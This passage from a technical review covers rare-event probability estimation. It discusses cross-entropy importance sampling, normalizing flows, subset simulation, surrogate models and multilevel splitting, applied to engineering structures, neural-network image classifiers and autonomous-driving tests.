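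The filtering version also usually has no resampling step. Without resampling, each weight is a product of more and more factors, so after enough readings one path has nearly all the weight. Adding resampling turns the method into a particle filter.

In *Sequential Monte Carlo for Bayesian Computation*, Del Moral, Doucet and Jasra use the broader term "sequential Monte Carlo" for both particle filters and the engineering method. Importance sampling of a language model's answers, with one ratio per token, is closer to particle filtering. Other names for the engineering method or close variants include bridge importance sampling, linked importance sampling and transitional Markov chain Monte Carlo. Neural bridge sampling, which researchers have applied to driving systems, is a related method.

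### The cross-entropy method

Sequential importance sampling represents each intermediate distribution by a population of cases. In the cross-entropy method, the tester instead uses a formula with adjustable parameters, such as a normal distribution with an unknown mean, and refits it at each level. The tester can draw independent cases directly from the fitted distribution, so Markov chains are unnecessary.

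Each round has two parts. The tester draws cases x_k from the current proposal distribution q and sets a level that a chosen fraction of them, say a tenth, exceed. The next proposal distribution q′ is the member of the chosen family that maximizes

Σ [r(x_k)/q(x_k)] ln q′(x_k),

where the sum covers only the cases above the level and r is the reference density. This is ordinary maximum-likelihood fitting with importance weights. It brings q′ as close as the family allows to the reference distribution above the level, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. Once the level reaches the failure threshold, the tester fits a last proposal distribution, draws a fresh sample from it, and applies the usual importance-sampling formula.

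The normal-tail example shows how efficient this can be. Suppose the tester uses normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, fits only the mean, and draws 1,000 cases per round.

| Proposal distribution centred at | Level | Weighted mean of cases above the level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.28 | 1.75 |
| 1.75 | 3.04 | 3.32 |
| 3.32 | 4 (failure) | 4.23 |
| 4.23 | Final sample | |

In the final sample, about 59% of the cases are failures, and a failure at x = 4 has a weight of 0.00034. The estimate has a relative error of about 7% after 4,000 evaluations, compared with about 31% for subset simulation after 4,600 evaluations with realistic correlation between cases. The final cases are independent, so the tester can reduce the error further by drawing more of them in parallel.

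This works because a normal distribution centred just beyond 4 closely matches the failure region. When the family of distributions fits badly, the estimate can look precise and still be wrong. In *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations*, Gao and Karniadakis (2025) tested an improved cross-entropy method on a problem with two variables and three failure regions. The method replaces the sharp level with Φ(−g/σ), so every case contributes to the fit. Each proposal distribution was a mixture of three components, so it could in principle have covered all three regions.

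In the version with the rarest failures, the estimates from 50 runs had a spread of only 7.4%, but their average differed from the direct Monte Carlo value by 24%. The sampler kept missing the third region. A tester who judged the method by how well repeated runs agreed would have trusted it. Starting with six components gave a 31% error in the average and a spread of 32%.

Gao and Karniadakis instead begin with a distribution that produces far more extreme cases, then gradually switch to a narrower one. They start with 20 components, and the fitting procedure removes the unnecessary ones. On the same problem, their average estimate was 8.4% away from the direct Monte Carlo value, which is much better, though the estimates' spread of 15% was twice that of the misleading ones.

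Choosing the number of mixture components is difficult even when the number of failure regions is known. Gao and Karniadakis found that, on a problem with four failure regions, a mixture of two components gave an average error of 3.7% at one of the rarest settings, while a mixture of four gave 58%. They suggest that uneven weights may be responsible. Geyer, Papaioannou and Straub (2019), in *Cross entropy-based importance sampling using Gaussian densities revisited*, also found that a single normal distribution outperformed a mixture, and that neither was suitable for problems with many variables.

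With 150 variables, a normal distribution with a full set of correlations has 11,475 parameters to fit, more than the number of cases in a typical population. For their fitted candidates, Wagner and colleagues used a distribution that models a case's direction and its distance from the centre separately and has only 153 parameters.

Fitting can also go wrong when the inputs are discrete, as in a network whose components either work or fail. If a particular component is never broken in the cases above the level, its fitted probability of failure is zero, and later samples will never include that failure. Chan, Papaioannou and Straub (2023), in *Bayesian improved cross entropy method with categorical mixture models*, reduce this overfitting by placing a prior distribution on the parameters.

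The cross-entropy method is a good choice when there are few variables and the tester has reason to expect one failure region, or a few of simple shape. For many variables or failure regions of unknown shape, subset simulation and sequential importance sampling are safer because they don't depend on a fitted formula. Subset simulation is the simpler of the two and also gives the whole curve of probabilities. Sequential importance sampling is preferable when the margin is meaningful and a version of the system that needs less compute is available for the early steps.

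### Learned proposals

A neural network can represent more complicated shapes than a mixture of standard distributions. Importance sampling also needs the probability density of every sample, which many generative networks cannot provide. Normalizing flows can. A flow transforms a simple random input z, usually standard normal, into a case x through a series of reversible steps. The density of x is

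q(x) = φ(z)/|det(∂x/∂z)|,

where φ is the density of z and the determinant measures how much the transformation stretches space around that point.

Training a flow to produce failures is hard because there are almost no failures to learn from. NOFIS, the method in *Rare Event Probability Learning by Normalizing Flows* (2023), therefore trains a series of flows on nested events of increasing severity. *Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025) starts from a trained flow and searches for a proposal distribution over the latent variable z instead of x. *Repulsive normalizing flow mixtures for adaptive importance sampling* (2026) combines several flows to cover separate failure regions.

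These methods still need a severity score or another way to recognize progress towards failure. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong et al., 2026) points out that NOFIS requires the tester to define the nested events in advance, and that FlowRES, another flow-based sampler, works on continuous physical systems, which leaves out discrete inputs such as text prompts.

A flow is most useful when each evaluation of the system takes a lot of computation, the inputs are continuous, and the tester will reuse the proposal distribution for many later samples. For a single estimate, training the flow may take more computation than it saves. A flow may also assign almost no probability to a failure region that was absent from its training data.

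## What engineering use has shown

Au and Beck designed subset simulation for structures under random forces. *Estimation of Small Failure Probabilities in High Dimensions by Subset Simulation* tests it on a linear oscillator, which behaves like a weight on a spring, under white noise, a force that changes at random from one instant to the next. It also tests the method on a five-storey building in an earthquake. For both, Au and Beck calculated the first-excursion probability, the chance that the response passes a permitted limit at any time during the shaking. The natural severity score is the largest response reached.

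Earthquake problems have many variables because the simulation needs a new random number at every time step. Simulating thirty seconds of shaking in steps of 0.02 seconds takes 1,500 random numbers, which is why Au and Beck needed Metropolis steps that check one variable at a time.

The oscillator is the easier problem because it is linear. Beck and Zuev describe a special form of importance sampling for linear systems under normally distributed forces. With N runs, its relative error is about 1/√N however rare the failure is, so 100 runs give an error of about 10%. Subset simulation is less accurate for the same number of runs. But the importance sampling method does not cover structures like the five-storey building, which is nonlinear and hysteretic, meaning that its response depends on how earlier shaking has deformed it.

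In *Subset Simulation and its Application to Seismic Risk Based on Dynamic Analysis* (2003), Au and Beck applied the method to linear and hysteretic structures under uncertain ground motions. They changed the algorithm so that engineers could make it more efficient by using what they already knew about a problem. They also studied the failing cases to learn which scenarios are probable when a structure fails. An engineer could use such cases to see, for example, whether a building fails mostly in very large earthquakes or in moderate ones with an unlucky pattern of shaking.

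### How many runs it saves

Beck and Zuev give a formula for the relative error δ of subset simulation. With a level probability of 0.1 and γ = 3, their typical value for the correlation factor in well-tuned chains, the total number of cases needed is

N ≈ 36 × (log₁₀(1/p))²/δ².

For a relative error of 30%, this gives:

| Failure probability | Cases with subset simulation | Cases with direct Monte Carlo | Ratio |
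|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1,600 | 1,100 | 0.7 |
| 0.001 | 3,600 | 11,000 | 3 |
| 0.0001 | 6,400 | 110,000 | 17 |
| 0.000001 | 14,400 | 11 million | 770 |
| 0.000000001 | 32,400 | 11 billion | 340,000 |

Beck and Zuev estimate that, for a failure probability of one in a million, direct Monte Carlo needs about 800 times as many samples as subset simulation to reach the same accuracy, a rounded figure. The two methods need the same number of samples when the failure probability is about 0.006, and direct Monte Carlo needs fewer above that.

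The six-storey steel frame that Zuev and colleagues tested has a failure probability of about 0.009, close to the point where subset simulation and direct Monte Carlo need similar numbers of evaluations. A subset simulation run with 1,000 cases per level and a level probability of 0.1 takes 1,900 evaluations, or 2,800 if it needs a second intermediate level. Direct Monte Carlo would need about 2,750 to reach the same 20% error. The frame was a good test of accuracy because direct sampling could check the answer, but it does not show that subset simulation needs fewer evaluations.

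In Wagner and colleagues' radioactive waste problem, the failure probability is about 0.00000047. Estimating it with a 10% error would take about 210 million cases with direct Monte Carlo, but about 140,000 with subset simulation, according to Beck and Zuev's formula. Nobody confirmed the answer by counting failures in direct Monte Carlo. The reference value came from subset simulation, so an error common to all its runs would have gone unnoticed.

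Beck and Zuev also compared methods on their noisy Lorenz system, varying how long it ran. A shorter run gives the trajectory less time to leave the ellipsoid, so failure becomes rarer. They used 10,000 cases for direct Monte Carlo and 2,000 per level for two versions of subset simulation, one with Markov chains and one that splits trajectories. Direct Monte Carlo found no failures in runs shorter than 15 seconds. The splitting version estimated a failure probability of zero for runs shorter than 12 seconds, probably because the copies of a trajectory had little time to diverge.

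Another limitation of splitting is that it can't explore uncertainty about the structure itself. Each copy continues from the moment its parent passed the level, which avoids simulating the first part again but means the copy must keep the parent's steel strength and damping. In *Application of subset simulation methods to reliability benchmark problems* (2007), Au, Ching and Beck tested a version that uses splitting, one that uses Markov chains, and a hybrid that uses both. Only the Markov chain version applied to all three of their benchmark problems. According to Beck and Zuev, the hybrid was slightly more accurate on the dynamic problems for the same amount of computation.

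### Why structures suited the method

A structural model calculates a displacement or a stress, so every run gives a margin from failure, and a slightly stronger earthquake usually changes that margin only slightly. Engineers also specify the distribution of every input, because the simulator can't run without it. Each run takes long enough to justify a more complicated method. Beck and Zuev list applications in fire risk, aerospace, nuclear, wind and geotechnical engineering, where models often have the same properties.

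Some models are too slow even for subset simulation. Walter, of France's atomic energy commission, says a single run takes from a few hours to several months. At two hours each, the 4,600 evaluations in the normal-tail example would take more than a year on one computer.

### Replacing the simulator

When a model is slow, engineers often run the simulator a limited number of times and fit a fast substitute, called a surrogate, to the results. They then apply direct Monte Carlo or subset simulation to the surrogate, which can evaluate a million cases quickly.

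A popular substitute for the simulator is a Gaussian process, also known as kriging. It predicts the margin of an untried case from the margins of similar cases, and gives a standard deviation for each prediction. Bousquet (2024), in *Computing conservative probabilities of rare events with surrogates*, notes that the computation needed to fit it grows with the cube of the number of simulator runs, so doubling the runs multiplies the computation by eight. Neural networks make weaker assumptions about how smoothly the margin varies. Other substitutes, such as support vector machines, learn only the boundary between safe and failing cases.

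The standard deviation tells the engineer where another run would be most useful. If the predicted margin is 5 and its standard deviation is 1, the chance that the case is on the other side of the boundary is about one in 3.5 million. If the predicted margin is 0.5, the chance is 31%. Active learning uses this in a loop:

1. Run the simulator on a small set of cases and fit the substitute.
2. Draw a large population from the reference distribution and predict every margin.
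3. Find the case whose predicted margin is smallest relative to its standard deviation, run the simulator on it, and refit the substitute.
4. Repeat until hardly any cases are in doubt, then count the predicted failures.

Bousquet describes AK-MCS, a widely used family of such methods. Other researchers combine the same kind of sequential choice with subset simulation, which helps when failures are so rare that even a large population in step 2 would contain none.

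The loop works poorly if the first set of cases includes no failures, and ordinary draws almost never will. Walter reports that earlier attempts to build a substitute during a multilevel splitting run placed far too many points in regions that later turned out not to matter. Walter's alternative moves a few cases into the failure region first, with about

d + 1 + N_fail × ln(1/p)

simulator runs, where d is the number of input variables and N_fail is the number of failing cases wanted. With ten variables, ten failing cases and p = 0.000001, that is about 149. A rough substitute decides most of the Metropolis moves, and the simulator checks progress from time to time. The resulting cases don't follow the reference distribution exactly, but they don't have to, since their only purpose is to train the substitute.

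### Small errors at the boundary

Errors in the substitute bias the estimate only near the failure boundary, because errors farther away leave the case on the same side. If a substitute in the normal-tail example places the boundary at 4.1 instead of 4, the estimate falls from 0.0000317 to 0.0000207, which is 35% too low. With the boundary at 4.5, the estimate would be about one-ninth of the correct value.

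Estimates for rarer failures are more sensitive to errors in the boundary. Moving a boundary from 2 to 2.1 lowers the probability by 21%, while moving it from 6 to 6.1 lowers it by 46%. Drawing more cases from the substitute doesn't help, because the estimate converges on the wrong value while its reported random error shrinks. Only more simulator runs near the boundary can correct it.

Most methods for estimating a small failure probability p come with a proof that the estimate approaches p as the number of simulator runs grows, but an engineer with 200 runs can't tell how far off the estimate still is. Bousquet, who works at the French electricity company EDF, considers this a serious obstacle to certifying nuclear plants or aircraft, and would prefer an upper bound that is almost certainly above p and less than ten times p.

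Engineers can get guaranteed bounds on the failure probability p when they know something about how the inputs affect failure. For example, if heavier loads can only make failure more likely, a beam that survives one run would also survive with lighter loads and equal or greater strength. Each run therefore identifies a whole block of cases as safe or failing, and together the blocks give lower and upper bounds on p. In experiments that Bousquet reports, with p = 0.0005 and 200 steps of the algorithm, the gap between the bounds was 4% of p with two variables, 2.65 times p with three, and 8.6 times p with four.

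Another approach uses a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the margin can change from one case to another. If a case has a large margin, all cases close enough to it must also be safe. With d variables and n runs, the gap between the upper and lower bounds on the failure probability shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/(d−1)), and no algorithm can do better from these assumptions alone. With 11 variables, halving the gap takes about 1,000 times as many runs.

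A simpler idea is to make the substitute deliberately pessimistic. The engineer runs the simulator on n fresh cases from the reference distribution, then lowers all of the substitute's margins until none of them is above the simulator's margin for the same case. A theorem that Bousquet adapts from earlier work says that, with probability 1 − α, the chance that the lowered substitute is still too optimistic about a new case is at most

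(C/n) × ln(n/α), where C is less than 6.

This guarantee is valid but weak for rare failures. With n = 1,000, α = 0.05 and C = 6, the limit is about 6%. Lowering it to one in a million would take about 130 million simulator runs, far more than the three million tests without a failure that the rule of three requires. The adjustment may still make an estimate safer in practice, but a few hundred runs are not enough for the theorem to guarantee that p is tiny.

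A Gaussian process can also mark out a region that, with high probability, contains all the failures. Bousquet reports that this took about 200 simulator runs on a real industrial problem with only two variables. The result depends on whether a Gaussian process suited that problem.

### Extrapolating from the early levels

Rashki, Faes and colleagues, in *Asymptotic subset simulation* (2025), save runs by stopping before the rarest levels. They weaken the system so that it fails more often, estimate its failure probability at a few degrees of weakness, and extend the trend to the original system. In their main version, a number λ sets the degree of weakness. The standard deviation of every input is 1/λ times its original value, so λ = 0.5 doubles it and λ = 1 restores it. They fit the curve

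p(λ) ≈ q × exp(−a(λ − b)^c)

to the early estimates and read off its value at λ = 1. The curve comes from extreme-value theory and assumes a Gumbel tail, as Jones and colleagues did when they forecast the worst queries to a language model.

In the normal-tail example, the failure probability is 0.0228 at λ = 0.5 and 0.00256 at λ = 0.7. If we simplify the fitted curve by setting b = 0 and c = 2, these two values determine the remaining parameters, and the extrapolated probability is 0.0000245, which is 23% below the true value. The two starting probabilities are easy to estimate, but extrapolation magnifies sampling error. If the estimate at λ = 0.7 were 20% too high, the extrapolated probability would rise by 77%.

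Rashki and colleagues report good results on nonlinear problems with many variables. They also show that the second-order reliability method, an older approximation based on the curvature of the failure boundary near its most probable point, is a special case of their curve. They warn that widening the spread of the inputs may not work when the failures form an island surrounded by safe inputs, because many of the more extreme inputs then fall beyond the island. For such problems they suggest weakening the system in other ways, such as reducing its resistance or increasing the load.

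Like the language-model forecasts, the fitted curve misses any kind of failure that contributes almost nothing to the early estimates, even if it accounts for most failures in the original system.

### What carries over to machine learning

Machine-learning testers have a clear advantage over structural engineers because they can run the real system. An engineer estimates the failure probability of a simulated building, and the real building may behave differently. Someone testing an image classifier runs the same network that its users will. The advantage is smaller for driving systems and agents, because the tester usually has to simulate their surroundings.

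The distribution of users' prompts is harder to write down than a language model's token probabilities, which are exact, or a distribution of future ground motions, which is always an approximation. Engineers who doubt their input distribution sometimes calculate a range for p instead of a single value, and Bousquet discusses methods for doing this. A language-model tester could repeat the estimate under several plausible prompt distributions and report the range.

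Testing a machine-learning system also usually takes less computing time than running an engineering model. OpenAI's deployment simulation showed that generating a million short answers from a language model is practical. With a million cases, direct Monte Carlo can estimate a probability of about one in 90,000 with a 30% error. Subset simulation is therefore most useful for failures rarer than that, or for long agent runs that take as much computing time as an engineering model.

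Discrete inputs, such as text, are a bigger difficulty. A tester can increase a load by 1%, but can't make a similarly small change to a sentence, where replacing one word may turn a refusal into a harmful answer. Metropolis steps can still work on text, but the usual Gaussian processes assume that the margin varies continuously, and the Lipschitz bounds assume a limit on how quickly it can change. Other bounds rely on heavier loads being consistently more dangerous than lighter ones, and words have no such order.

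Images are closer to engineering inputs, because pixel values are almost continuous and a classifier's logits provide a margin. Bousquet notes that there are ways to calculate tight Lipschitz constants for neural networks, so the Lipschitz assumption is easier to check for a network than for many physical simulators. But images have too many variables for the general bound to be practical. Even a small image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784, and halving the gap between the limits would multiply the number of runs by 2^783.

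Splitting also works on generated text, but as with buildings, it doesn't vary the inputs that were fixed at the start. If a tester copies a half-written answer and lets the model finish each copy differently, all the copies keep the same prompt, just as all the copies of an earthquake simulation keep the same steel properties, so the result is a failure probability for that prompt only. To cover a distribution of prompts, the tester has to repeat the estimate for many prompts or combine splitting with Markov chain steps that change the prompt.

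A small language model could substitute for a large one, but the boundary problem would probably be severe. The two models may agree on nearly all prompts and still fail on different ones, and an estimate of rare failures depends on the prompts where they disagree.

Engineers can also use physical knowledge to check whether a run has missed a way the system can fail. *Subset sampling method*, part of the manual for the OpenTURNS software library, warns that some failure boundaries can cause large errors in the algorithm's estimate, and recommends using any insight into the system's physical behaviour to avoid them. An engineer who knows that a frame can sway too far or buckle can look for both among the failing cases, but nobody has a comparable list of failures for language models.

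## Image classifiers and driving systems

Webb and colleagues brought multilevel splitting to neural networks in a paper posted in 2018 and published the next year. They estimated how often small random changes to an image alter a classifier's answer. Work on driving systems began at about the same time but used a different method and a much less certain reference distribution.

### Random noise on an image

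In Webb and colleagues' image tests, the reference distribution is uniform over all images in which no pixel differs from the original by more than ε, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. The severity score is the highest logit among the other labels minus the logit of the network's original label, so the network's answer changes when the score reaches zero. Each combination of image and ε has its own failure probability.

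Each Metropolis move adds a random amount to each pixel. Since the reference density is uniform over the permitted range, the Metropolis rule accepts any candidate that stays in range and passes the current level.

Webb and colleagues first tested splitting on a small network with six inputs that predicts whether two cars will collide. Researchers in formal verification had written 500 properties for the network and established that 172 can be violated and the other 328 cannot. Splitting, with 10,000 cases per level, classified all 500 correctly. Direct Monte Carlo with ten billion samples missed eight of the rarest violations. A typical splitting run took about three seconds, compared with three minutes for direct Monte Carlo.

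In these runs, each case took 1,000 Metropolis steps per level, so every new level needed ten million evaluations. By the error formula for independent cases, direct Monte Carlo would match the runs' precision with fewer evaluations when p is one in 100,000. It would need about four times as many as the runs used when p is one in a million, and about 1,500 times as many when p is one in a billion.

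Webb and colleagues then tested image classifiers on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. On MNIST, 250 Metropolis steps gave acceptable accuracy and 1,000 gave high accuracy. CIFAR-10 has about four times as many input variables and needed more steps. Their largest network had about two million parameters and classified photographs into 100 categories. Memory limited them to 300 cases per level, but the estimates still agreed with direct Monte Carlo where it found enough failures to compare.

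On the collision network, Webb and colleagues checked accuracy only for properties with a probability above about three in ten million. In another experiment, they set the algorithm's minimum probability at e^−250, or about 3 in 10^109. No direct test can check an estimate that small, and small errors could add up over the 109 levels needed to reach it.

They also found that a level probability of 0.1 worked better than 0.25 or 0.5, both of which biased the estimates. Taking more Metropolis steps reduced this bias. These results support the earlier concern that keeping half the cases makes neighbouring levels too similar.

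### What formal verification adds

Sampling cannot prove that no failure exists, as a formal proof can, but a failure found by sampling is as conclusive as a counterexample from a verifier.

Webb and colleagues combined the two on a digit classifier during Wong and Kolter's training procedure, which makes networks provably robust to small changes. Training for changes of up to 0.1 improved robustness to random changes of up to 0.2, but robustness to changes of up to 0.3 began to fall after about 20 rounds. The formal method ran out of memory at 0.2 and 0.3, so it could not have been used to find this.

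The share of images that a verifier proves robust is a lower bound on the true share, because the proof may fail even when an image is robust. Sampling gives an upper bound, apart from random error, because it may miss failures.

### Certifying with two cases

*Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2021) replaces an estimate of the failure probability with a yes-or-no decision. The tester chooses a critical probability p_c, runs the last-particle method for a fixed number of replacements, and certifies the network unless the whole population has reached failure by then.

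With only two cases and a failure probability of p = 10^−10, reaching failure takes 46 replacements on average. About one run in 100 would last for 64 replacements without reaching failure, so a network whose run lasts that long probably has a failure probability below 10^−10. At 50 Metropolis steps per replacement, the test takes about 3,200 evaluations.

Tit and colleagues calculate that their procedure takes about 10,000 times less computation than Webb and colleagues', measured by evaluation counts rather than running times. Much of the saving comes from using only two cases, which are enough to make a decision but too few for a useful estimate. With p = 10^−10, a typical run would make 46 replacements and return 2^−46, which is about 7,000 times too low. The estimate is unbiased only because occasional runs return far higher values.

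Tit and colleagues tested the method on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, checking five properties on each of 45 networks. The sampling test certified every case that a complete formal verifier had certified, and reached a decision on six that the verifier could not settle. It also certified nine cases that the verifier had rejected, even with p_c set at 10^−50. Tit and colleagues conclude that p_c was still too high. Another possibility is that the sampler never found the failure region in two cases that used 40 steps per replacement. Ten repeat runs gave the same decisions, which fits either explanation.

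On MNIST they compared the test with DeepPoly, a faster verifier that sometimes fails to prove robustness when it exists.

| Largest change per pixel | Images DeepPoly certified | Images the sampling test certified |
|---|---|---|
| 0.015 | 82% | 99% |
| 0.03 | 62% | 97% |
| 0.06 | 28% | 93% |
| 0.1 | 22% | 85% |

The true share of images with no failures should lie between the two columns. At 0.1 the gap between them is too wide to estimate that share with much precision. Some images in the gap may have no failures, and others may have failures that random noise would almost never trigger.

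The test also scales to ImageNet, a collection of full-size photographs, where each image took 1,000 to 1,600 network evaluations and at most about 34 seconds. With p_c = 10^−15, it certified 81% of images for the ResNet50 network when pixels could change by up to 0.02, and 59% when they could change by up to 0.06.

All these tests treat the network as a black box, although its gradients are easy to compute. Tit and colleagues used the gradients in their next estimator, presented in *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation* (2023). *Fast Reliability Estimation for Neural Networks with Adversarial Attack-Driven Importance Sampling* (Tit and Furon, 2024) uses an adversarial attack to find a vulnerable region, then samples there. Its estimates were accurate on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but the method depends on how well the attack works and cannot handle images as large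 as ImageNet's. More recently, Wang and colleagues tested SCARCE on digit classification, among other problems. SCARCE keeps subset simulation's levels and Markov chain steps.

### Why rare under noise can still mean easy to attack

Suppose a simple classifier adds up the pixels of a 28-by-28 image with weights of equal size but different signs, and its answer changes if an attacker shifts every pixel by ε/10 in the worst direction, for a total shift of 78.4ε. Random noise can shift each pixel by up to ε, ten times as much, but most of it cancels out in the sum, which has a standard deviation of only 28ε/√3, or about 16.2ε. Failure is therefore 4.85 standard deviations away and happens about six times in ten million.

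A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values. An attacker can still fool the same kind of classifier by changing each value by only ε/10, so it is no harder to attack than the first classifier. But failure under random noise is now 9.6 standard deviations away and has a probability of about 4 in 10^22. A tiny failure probability under noise may therefore mainly reflect the number of pixel values.

The probability of failure is the right measure for random faults, such as sensor noise, provided that the noise in the test resembles the noise in use. Webb and colleagues say that the distance to the nearest failure may matter more when there is an effective adversary, and that failures could lie in a region of the input space that has zero probability.

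Training a network to withstand attacks does not automatically make it robust to random noise, or vice versa. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) compares a CIFAR-10 network trained on random noise with one trained against attacks. When tested under noise, the attack-trained network classified most images either almost always correctly or almost always incorrectly. The noise-trained network had many images in between, and it did better on average because it was somewhat robust on more images. An average failure probability does not show how failures are distributed across images, which matters if the same image or scene recurs.

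### Learning which traffic is dangerous

In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) applied the cross-entropy method to driving. They simulated about 2 km of Interstate 80 in Emeryville, California, with six vehicles, one of them driven by the system under test. A game engine produced realistic camera images, so they could test the whole system, from perception to steering.

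To model how people drive for the reference distribution, O'Kelly and colleagues trained neural networks to imitate drivers in US Department of Transportation videos of the same road. Alongside them, they trained a second network to distinguish the imitation from real driving. They trained several imitators and fitted a normal distribution to the 404 weights in the last layer, so that each simulation would use a slightly different driving style. They also drew random starting positions, directions and speeds for each simulation.

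The severity score was the shortest time to collision during a run, so lower values were more dangerous. The cross-entropy search gradually shifted the traffic distribution towards lower scores, and the weights corrected for the shift. In the shifted distribution, traffic tended to box in the tested car, and the vehicles behind it drove 20% faster.

For a driving system that relied on lidar, which measures distances with a laser, O'Kelly and colleagues estimated the following numbers of dangerous runs per million, with standard errors:

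| Time-to-collision threshold | Direct Monte Carlo, 1.3 million runs | Direct Monte Carlo, 100,000 runs | Cross-entropy, 100,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 12.4 ± 3.1 | 20 ± 14.1 | 19.8 ± 8.9 |
| 0.15 | 80.6 ± 7.9 | 100 ± 31.6 | 66.1 ± 15 |
| 0.19 | 1,330 ± 32 | 1,320 ± 115 | 1,080 ± 95 |
| 0.20 | 1,860 ± 38 | 1,850 ± 136 | 1,640 ± 140 |

Across all the experiments, the learned distribution produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as direct sampling, not counting the simulations used to find that distribution. For the lidar system, this search took 100 rounds of 5,000 simulations, which brought the total for the cross-entropy estimates to 600,000 runs. With the same number of runs, direct Monte Carlo would have had a standard error of about 4.5 per million at the rarest threshold, half that of the cross-entropy estimate.

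The method did reduce the number of runs needed for a second system, which drove from camera images and took about 15 times as long to simulate. The search took only 20,000 runs, and the estimate took another 50,000. At the rarest threshold, the estimate was 58.7 ± 18.2 per million. If that estimate is right, direct Monte Carlo would have needed about 2.5 times as many runs as the search and estimate combined to reach the same precision.

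The cross-entropy estimates may also suffer from under-coverage. They were below the best direct Monte Carlo estimate at three of the four thresholds in the table, and at all four for the camera-based system. The thresholds share samples, so these are not seven independent results, and chance could explain some of the gap. But the learned distribution of starting conditions had half the variance of the original, and a narrow proposal distribution can easily miss unusual failures.

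O'Kelly and colleagues scored severity by time to collision, measured from the centre of the car, and stopped each run at impact. A sideswipe brings another vehicle closer to the centre than a front or rear collision does, so sideswipes were common among the lowest-scoring runs. With a different severity score, the sampler would have concentrated on different crashes.

In *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019), members of the same team, used adaptive importance sampling to test OpenPilot, a commercial driving system from Comma AI. They called it the first independent evaluation of a complete commercial system. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022) used a neural network to design the proposal distribution and reported needing 43 times fewer samples than direct Monte Carlo. It also warned that when failures are rare, their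 probability can be dangerously underestimated, and that this error is extremely hard to detect.

### Neural bridge sampling

Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, moved a population towards failure gradually, as sequential importance sampling does. If g is the margin left before failure, their intermediate distributions multiply the reference density by

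exp(−βg) when g is positive, and 1 when the case has failed.

A case with a margin of 2 keeps 14% of its original density at β = 1 and 0.25% at β = 3. The algorithm raises β in stages. At each stage, it resamples the population and moves the cases by Hamiltonian steps, which use the gradient of the margin to push them towards failure.

After each step, the algorithm needs the ratio of the new distribution's total mass to the old one's. Ordinary reweighting calculates this from the old population only. Bridge sampling uses both populations:

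ratio = (average of √w over the old cases) ÷ (average of 1/√w over the new cases),

where w is a case's new unnormalized density divided by its old one. Each average equals the same overlap integral divided by the mass of its own distribution, so the integral cancels. Taking square roots also makes the weights less uneven.

The estimate is still poor when neighbouring distributions barely overlap, so Sinha and colleagues train a normalizing flow at each level to transform the population into an approximately standard normal distribution. This makes neighbouring populations much more alike and oddly shaped failure regions easier for the Hamiltonian steps to explore. Training the flow requires no extra simulations, and using it takes only two more evaluations per case at each level.

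They gave each method the same budget of 50,000 to 100,000 simulations and repeated it ten times. Converted from their squared errors, the typical relative errors were:

| Test | Failure probability | Direct Monte Carlo | Multilevel splitting | Neural bridge sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula with two variables | 0.0000036 | 109% | 13% | 7% |
| Car climbing a hill | 0.000016 | 49% | 74% | 31% |
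| First rocket | 0.000023 | 105% | 18% | 10% |
| Second rocket | 0.00024 | 29% | 12% | 9% |
| First racing system | about 0.000025 | 104% | 101% | 48% |
| Second racing system | about 0.0000095 | 98% | 90% | 35% |

Direct Monte Carlo would need about 100 times as many simulations to match neural bridge sampling for the first rocket, but only about 2.5 times as many for the car on the hill. Splitting did worse than direct sampling for the car because the failure region has an awkward shape. The racing figures include only random variation, since even two million direct simulations did not determine the true probabilities precisely.

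Researchers had formally verified the hill-climbing controller, but only for cars that start at rest. When Sinha and colleagues added a small random starting speed, the controller failed 16 times in a million.

The racing systems had nearly identical average scores, 903 and 899, yet one had disastrous runs about 2.6 times as often as the other. Developers comparing only their averages would have missed this. The simulator could not supply gradients, so Sinha and colleagues took them from a Gaussian process fitted to its results.

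None of these tests involved road traffic. The rocket's 100 variables describe gusts of wind and the racing simulator's 24 describe the track, so the tests provide little evidence of how well the method works when the variables describe other drivers.

### When the simulated traffic is wrong

All these methods estimate the failure probability in the simulator. If r is the density of each case in the traffic model and r* is its density on real roads, then

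real failure probability = simulated failure probability × average of r*/r over the simulated failures,

as long as the simulator gets the outcome of each case right and the model gives every real failure some probability. If most crashes begin with a sudden cut-in, and cut-ins are five times as common on the road as in the model, the estimate will be about five times too low. With a second plausible traffic model, a tester can use the same formula to recalculate the estimate from the failures already found.

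Models that reproduce ordinary driving well can still give very inaccurate crash rates. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (2025) compares two models of the random variation in people's driving. With a normal distribution, human-driven vehicles had no crashes in 35.3 million simulated miles, whereas the real rate of about two per million miles would have produced about 70. With a power-law distribution, in which large deviations are much more common, they had 3.1 crashes per million miles. This rate did not differ significantly from the real one, but the reported test statistic implies only about four simulated crashes, so the agreement is rough.

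Another approach is to adjust the traffic model until its crashes match official statistics. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) does this for the Driving Intelligence Test, which estimates an autonomous vehicle's crash rate. The method assigns a probability to each kind of human error and estimates how much each error contributes to each kind of crash. An optimizer then chooses the probabilities that bring the simulated crash frequencies closest to the real ones. The calculation assumes that the crashes caused by an error increase in proportion to its probability. This holds only for small changes, so the method alternates between adjusting the probabilities and rerunning the simulation.

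This corrects the overall rates, which is a large improvement on a model in which no crashes occur. But different combinations of errors could produce the same overall rates, and an autonomous vehicle may handle one error well and another badly. People may also drive differently around an autonomous vehicle.

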